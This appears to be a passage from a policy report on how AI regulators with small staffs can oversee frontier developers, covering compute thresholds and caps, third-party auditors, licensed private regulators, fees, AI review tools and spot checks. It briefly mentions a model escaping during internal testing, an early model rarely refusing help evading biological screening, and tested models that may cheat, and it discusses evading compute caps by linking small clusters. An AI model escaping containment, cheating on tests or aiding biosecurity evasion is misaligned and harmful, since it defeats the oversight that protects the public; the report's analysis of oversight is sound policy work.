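The American threshold will probably follow the same course a few years later. Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures cover only notable models, so the totals could be higher.

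A threshold that moves with the technology would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning also considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. At the middle level, first reviews of these models would take about 1,900 to 2,200 person-days a year. That is slightly more than the EU safety unit has under the low estimate and less than half of what it has under the high one.

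A relative threshold releases models from supervision as the leaders pull ahead, even if those models are as dangerous as before. It also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run, which the developer may keep secret. The regulator could instead set a fixed threshold and raise it every year or two, aiming for about as many filings as its staff can review. It would be openly acknowledging its limited capacity, but the threshold would reflect its budget as well as the risk.

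### Caps on training compute

Some campaigners and researchers want a limit that no developer may exceed. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligent AI, proposed an international agreement that would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* the same year. These caps differ by a factor of 1,000. The lower one would forbid every model on Epoch AI's list, and the higher one would allow runs of up to 100 times the EU threshold. Enforcement costs can't settle the choice between them, which depends on how much risk one sees in larger models.

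After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) reported that AI laboratories also wanted government-backed ways to verify a slowdown, since a company that slows down alone could lose ground to less careful rivals. The Centre for Future Generations considers treaties worthless if countries cannot check each other's compliance, and it sees control of computing power as the most likely way to check.

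To verify a cap, inspectors would first have to find the chips, which they could do by combining sales records, customs data and visits to data centres. The institute's proposal would require owners to register clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a single unregistered cluster could not quickly break the cap. A hundred such clusters, secretly linked, might do it in under three weeks, so inspectors would also have to look for connections between small sites.

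Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing. A data centre serving millions of users may have an electricity bill much like that of one training a model. Inspectors would need logs they could trust, or monitoring equipment that the owner could not tamper with. They would need this information during the training run, because a later report would come too late to stop the forbidden model from being made.

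A cap must also count all the compute a model receives, even when different companies add it. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24. If a second company then adds 3 × 10^24, neither has exceeded the cap on its own, but the finished model has received 1.2 × 10^25. The EU's one-third rule would not make the second company a provider, because it added exactly a third of the original compute and the rule requires more than a third. That may be tolerable for deciding who files a report, but it would be a serious gap in a ban.

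Mistakes near the threshold also do more harm under a cap than under a notification rule. If the EU wrongly judges a model to be below its notification threshold, the Commission can still designate it later. If inspectors enforcing a cap wrongly stop a training run, the developer may lose months of work, and if they wrongly let one continue, they have allowed what the law was meant to prevent. A 30% margin of error would be hard to accept in either case. The legislature could reduce disputes over measurement by setting the cap well below the level it considers dangerous and exempting nobody, so that inspectors could treat any large unexplained run as a violation.

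Better training methods would gradually weaken even a perfectly enforced cap. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after two years a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that once took 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The government would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring smaller clusters within its scope and give inspectors more sites to check.

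## Ways to make a small staff go further

A blunt rule saves expert time, but even a cap on compute needs inspectors who can tell what the chips are doing. Supporters of detailed rules propose to address the shortage of experts by using private auditors, licensed private regulators, borrowed academics and AI tools, or by using existing government staff more selectively. Each proposal still leaves the government with some work it cannot delegate.

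### Why Gujarat's auditors misreported

A third-party auditor is a private body that checks a company's compliance on behalf of the regulator or in its place. The best evidence on whether such auditors report honestly comes from Gujarat, where the pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. Since 1996, the state's High Court has required certain highly polluting plants to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

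The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. A plant could look for a lenient auditor and make payment depend on the result, so lenient auditors got more work. Once they had agreed on a result, the auditor could also save money by not measuring anything. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them, which weakened the threat to withdraw certificates.

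Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with 473 plants over two years. For a random half of the plants, the researchers chose the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of the auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter receiving 35,000.

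Readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, show how much the auditors had been making up. Honest readings should fall just below the legal limit about as often as readings from the rechecks do.

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

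Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in reports from auditors hired by the plants than in the rechecks. With assigned auditors, the gap was about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution when they were assigned than when plants hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

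The plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties from an accurate report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found emissions above ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases just above the limit.

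Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, auditors could take the higher pay and go on inventing readings. The package cost about $1,300 per plant, and they tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300.

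### What an AI regulator could copy

The trial is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects their honesty, but weaker evidence that auditors can enforce a detailed rule. Gujarat's auditors were checking numerical limits, so a second team could check their readings by measuring the same chimney ten days later with the same equipment. An AI regulator could repeat a capability test or recount a model's training compute. But two competent reviewers might honestly disagree about whether a developer's remaining risk is acceptable.

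Rechecking could still save a lot of time. If 15 providers each released three models a year, reviewing them all and retesting one risk per model would take about 8,590 days. Repeating a fifth of that work would take about 1,720 days, which the EU's safety unit could just manage under the low estimate of its staff time. The auditors would need the equivalent of 43 full-time reviewers for the full workload. They could pay more than the European Commission and hire people of any nationality, but some of their hires would probably come from the AI Office.

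With so few AI developers, random rechecks would also do less to deter each auditor from filing false reports. A team in Gujarat could audit 15 plants three times a year and expect about nine rechecks. At the same one-in-five recheck rate, an AI auditor with three clients a year would have about an even chance of facing none. An AI regulator would therefore need to recheck a larger share of audits or impose a heavier penalty for false reports.

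Random assignment is also harder when the auditor needs months to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. They warn that their findings may not apply to other industries, and that even in Gujarat the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Laws on auditing AI developers

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed the law on 6 July 2026, and audits begin in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law sets competence standards for auditors, screens them for conflicts of interest and requires them to publish reports. It adds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require no audits.

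However, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer hires its own auditor. Gujarat's failed system worked the same way and also had rules about competence and rotation. Illinois has two advantages over it. Outsiders can criticise a published report, and a well-known audit firm has more to lose than a small one in Gujarat. But the auditor still knows that the developer can replace it for being too strict.

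The auditors also have a narrower job than a reviewer at the AI Office. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), they confirm that a company has followed its own published framework. A company that promised little would find it easier to pass. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without national standards (PYMNTS, *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*). The objection is fair where a framework is vague. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a certain test every three months, but has to judge whether its precautions were "appropriate". The state could reduce the problem by requiring measurable commitments, but it would then need experts to decide what those should be.

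The attorney general alone is responsible for enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so that office will need someone who can recognise a poor audit.

California has started by building a supply of auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes two laws, one on organisations that verify AI systems and one creating a state registry of AI auditors. A California State Assembly analysis, written before final passage, describes the verification organisations as auditors that a state agency has recognised for their expertise. They would check either compliance with state law or performance against an advanced safety standard. The state is due to certify them by 2028, and before then it has to learn how to judge whether an AI auditor is competent.

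Outside testers can already find problems that a developer has missed. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, access to GPT-6.2 Astra, including versions without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that, with its separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after it got access and four days before release. The full product's filters had blocked these requests throughout, so the update fixed a second layer of defence. The finding also concerned only biology, one of the four risks that a model report must cover in the EU.

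A government could keep developers' money out of the process entirely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the US government's classified assessments of AI models' hacking abilities. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on the companies they would assess. Federal agencies would make the final decision. This is closer to Gujarat's central fund than the Illinois law is, but few governments have such laboratories.

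No choice of auditor solves the scientific problem of designing good tests, and even an honest auditor will report the wrong answer if the test is bad. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to know.

### Licensed private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies write the standards and check that developers meet them. A government commission would license several of these bodies based on their technical competence and independence from industry. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them once a year and certify those that met its safety and security standards.

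In return, the developer would be protected from tort lawsuits by victims who seek compensation when customers misuse its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if one escaped during internal testing, so OpenAI would not have been protected after the Hugging Face break-in.

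Ball argues that specialised private bodies would understand developers better than a central regulator could and would adapt faster, and that competition between them would keep costs down and encourage new methods, including using AI to write tests and monitor companies. Ball also thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards, since judges and juries without technical expertise would set them case by case. Ball sees AI as a general technology like the telephone, and telephone companies are not liable when fraudsters use their lines.

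Competition could also lead developers to choose the most lenient body, as plants in Gujarat chose lenient auditors. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would end legal protection for all its clients. A careful developer would then have a reason to avoid a body that was lax with others.

The commission would still have to supervise these bodies. That would be less work than regulating developers directly, because it would have far fewer bodies to oversee than a regulator has filings to review. But to find out whether a body had ignored a developer's failures, the commission would have to know what the developer had done, so it would need some of the same engineers and access as an ordinary regulator. Ball expects the federal government to have more of this expertise than the states.

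The commission might also be reluctant to use its strongest power. If two bodies each covered five developers, revoking one body's licence could strip protection from all five, including some that had done nothing wrong. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors hesitated over much smaller steps. The threat of losing protection also works best when harm follows quickly from lax oversight. If a developer thinks a disaster is unlikely or many years away, it might accept the risk of losing its protection after one.

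Nobody has tested the proposal on AI developers, and if a private body failed, victims of ordinary negligence would have lost the right to sue. Ball suggests weaker versions that would limit this loss. The protection could apply only below a certain level of damage, such as $500 million, or courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care and let victims try to prove otherwise. Either version would keep the courts as a second check on a private body that the commission was too weak to supervise.

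Some of these ideas have reached legislation. According to the California Senate Rules Committee (2026), the state's bill on verification organisations came from Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when the paper appeared.

### Borrowed experts and industry fees

A regulator can also borrow experts for particular tasks. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent members, according to Politis. If each gave ten days a year, they would provide 600 days, enough for four reviews at the middle level. That is about a third of the safety unit's time under the low estimate. The panel should be most useful for questions that come up rarely, such as whether a biological test measures a real danger, since the AI Office can't employ a specialist in every field. The office still needs permanent staff to ask the panel the right questions, check members for conflicts of interest and turn their advice into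 decisions that can survive a court challenge.

Contractors can give more time than academics with other jobs, but their work can be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for (Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*). At the Institute for Progress's cost per employee, the same money would pay for about 230 person-days, considerably more than a middle-level review of a whole filing takes. A regulator without a computing budget may have to accept credits from the company it is investigating.

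Fees are one way to fund a regulator. New York and Illinois both charge large developers assessments for this purpose, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The companies can easily afford to pay. In Illinois, the audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). A middle-level review would cost about $236,000, or about 0.05% of that threshold.

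A regulator can fund more staff by charging fees to the companies it regulates. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for approval of a new drug. The agency used the money to hire many more reviewers, and review times fell by roughly half during the 1990s. In exchange for the fees, the FDA accepted deadlines for its decisions. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its goals with the industry.

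Critics worry that this makes the agency too eager to please the companies that fund it. The deadlines are a more specific concern. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. If Carpenter was right, the deadlines attached to the money caused the harm, and a legislature could avoid some of it by setting a permanent levy in law without promising companies a decision by a certain date.

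A further problem for an AI regulator is that it would have few companies to charge. If five developers shared the cost equally and one left the market, the regulator would lose a fifth of its fee income unless it charged the others more. Fees also don't change hiring rules, so the AI Office would still have to recruit EU citizens on the Commission's pay scales, however much it collected.

### AI tools for reviewers

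Regulators could try using AI to help each reviewer get more done. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewer is checking that a filing is complete or judging whether the safety measures it describes are adequate.

An AI tool is well suited to the first task. It can check for the five random samples required from each test, compare a new model report with the previous one, or find a safeguard that appears in the framework but not in the report. A person can confirm each answer on the relevant page. Standard formats make this easier, as they seem to have done for the SEC's staff.

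The FDA introduced an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. Staff can use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and identify sites that may need an inspection. In July, employees told CNN that it had invented studies. Such errors are less dangerous when a reviewer has the original document open than when the reviewer relies on the tool for information about the scientific literature.

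*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to judging adequacy. Experienced researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the experts gave the two proposals clearly different scores and felt confident about them. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

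The margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Baig and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

For the invented AI office, whether a reviewer is right 60% or 77% of the time could decide whether developers report honestly. Suppose a reviewer with 60% accuracy reads every filing, catching 60% of dishonest developers but also wrongly condemning 40% of honest ones. With a €50 million penalty, a dishonest developer expects to pay €30 million and an honest one €20 million. Honesty therefore saves €10 million in expected penalties, less than the €20 million gain from misreporting. At 77% accuracy, honesty would save €27 million, which exceeds that gain.

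This is only an illustration, because choosing the better of two research proposals is different from finding a flaw in a safety argument. A model can examine the test results in a filing, while judging proposals requires predicting which research will be useful. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* also objected that the experts seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little computing and could not search the web. Both might judge better with more effort. The study is therefore a reason not to let a model decide alone whether a filing is adequate, but it doesn't rule out using one as an assistant.

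AI could still save a useful amount of time. At the middle level, reviewing a filing takes 135 days, including 40 for reading the framework and the capability evidence and 40 for new capability tests. AI agents can now do much of the software work of running tests. If they halved the time for both tasks, the review would take 95 days, and the same staff could handle about 40% more filings. Reviewers would still need to check whether the agents had run the right tests and whether the tested model had cheated.

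Developers can use the same AI tools as the regulator. A company that knows which model the regulator uses could keep rewriting its report until the model no longer flagged problems, without making its product any safer. The regulator would also have to be careful about using one company's model to review that company or a competitor. It could compare the answers of models from several developers, and give some filings to human reviewers who had not seen the models' answers.

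### Spot checks, whistleblowers and incident reports

If outside help is not enough, a regulator can review some filings thoroughly and rely on other signals to find problems in the rest. With twenty filings, the hypothetical office has a 30% chance of detecting a misreport, but it needs a 40% chance to make honest reporting worthwhile for filers.

With random spot checks, no developer can be sure that the office won't read its filing. The checks can also change behaviour beyond the filings that reviewers read. In Gujarat, auditors who had recently faced a surprise recheck under the old system reported more accurately afterwards, although Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. Random rechecks worked better there than extra random inspections did in the 2018 trial, perhaps because they tested auditors who each reported on many plants. An AI office could choose most of the filings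 it reviews according to risk and a few at random.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a filing leaves out, such as a test that the company decided not to run. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an employee will report a misreport and provide enough evidence to prove it. If this is independent of the office's own reviews, the chance of detection rises to:

1 − (70% × 80%) = 44%

The expected penalty is then €22 million, and honesty is worthwhile again. But if following up the tips took 100 of the office's 1,000 days, the office could review only nine filings, and the expected penalty would fall to €20.8 million, barely above the gain. Many mistaken or malicious tips could make the office worse off.

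The law can affect how many useful tips a regulator receives. Illinois combines whistleblower protection with confidential channels for reporting safety concerns (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*) and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting process. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Internal reporting may get a problem fixed sooner, but it helps the regulator detect the problem only if the concern eventually reaches the regulator.

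Reviewers can use incident reports to choose which claims to test. If a model escapes from an environment that its developer had described as secure, the office can start with the developer's security claims instead of rereading the whole filing. This is most useful for failures that are fairly common and visible. If a misreport had a 2% chance of causing a visible incident in a given year, incident reports would raise the chance of detection in the example only from 44% to 45%. If a misreport could lead to a rare catastrophe, the office would have to find it before anything happened.
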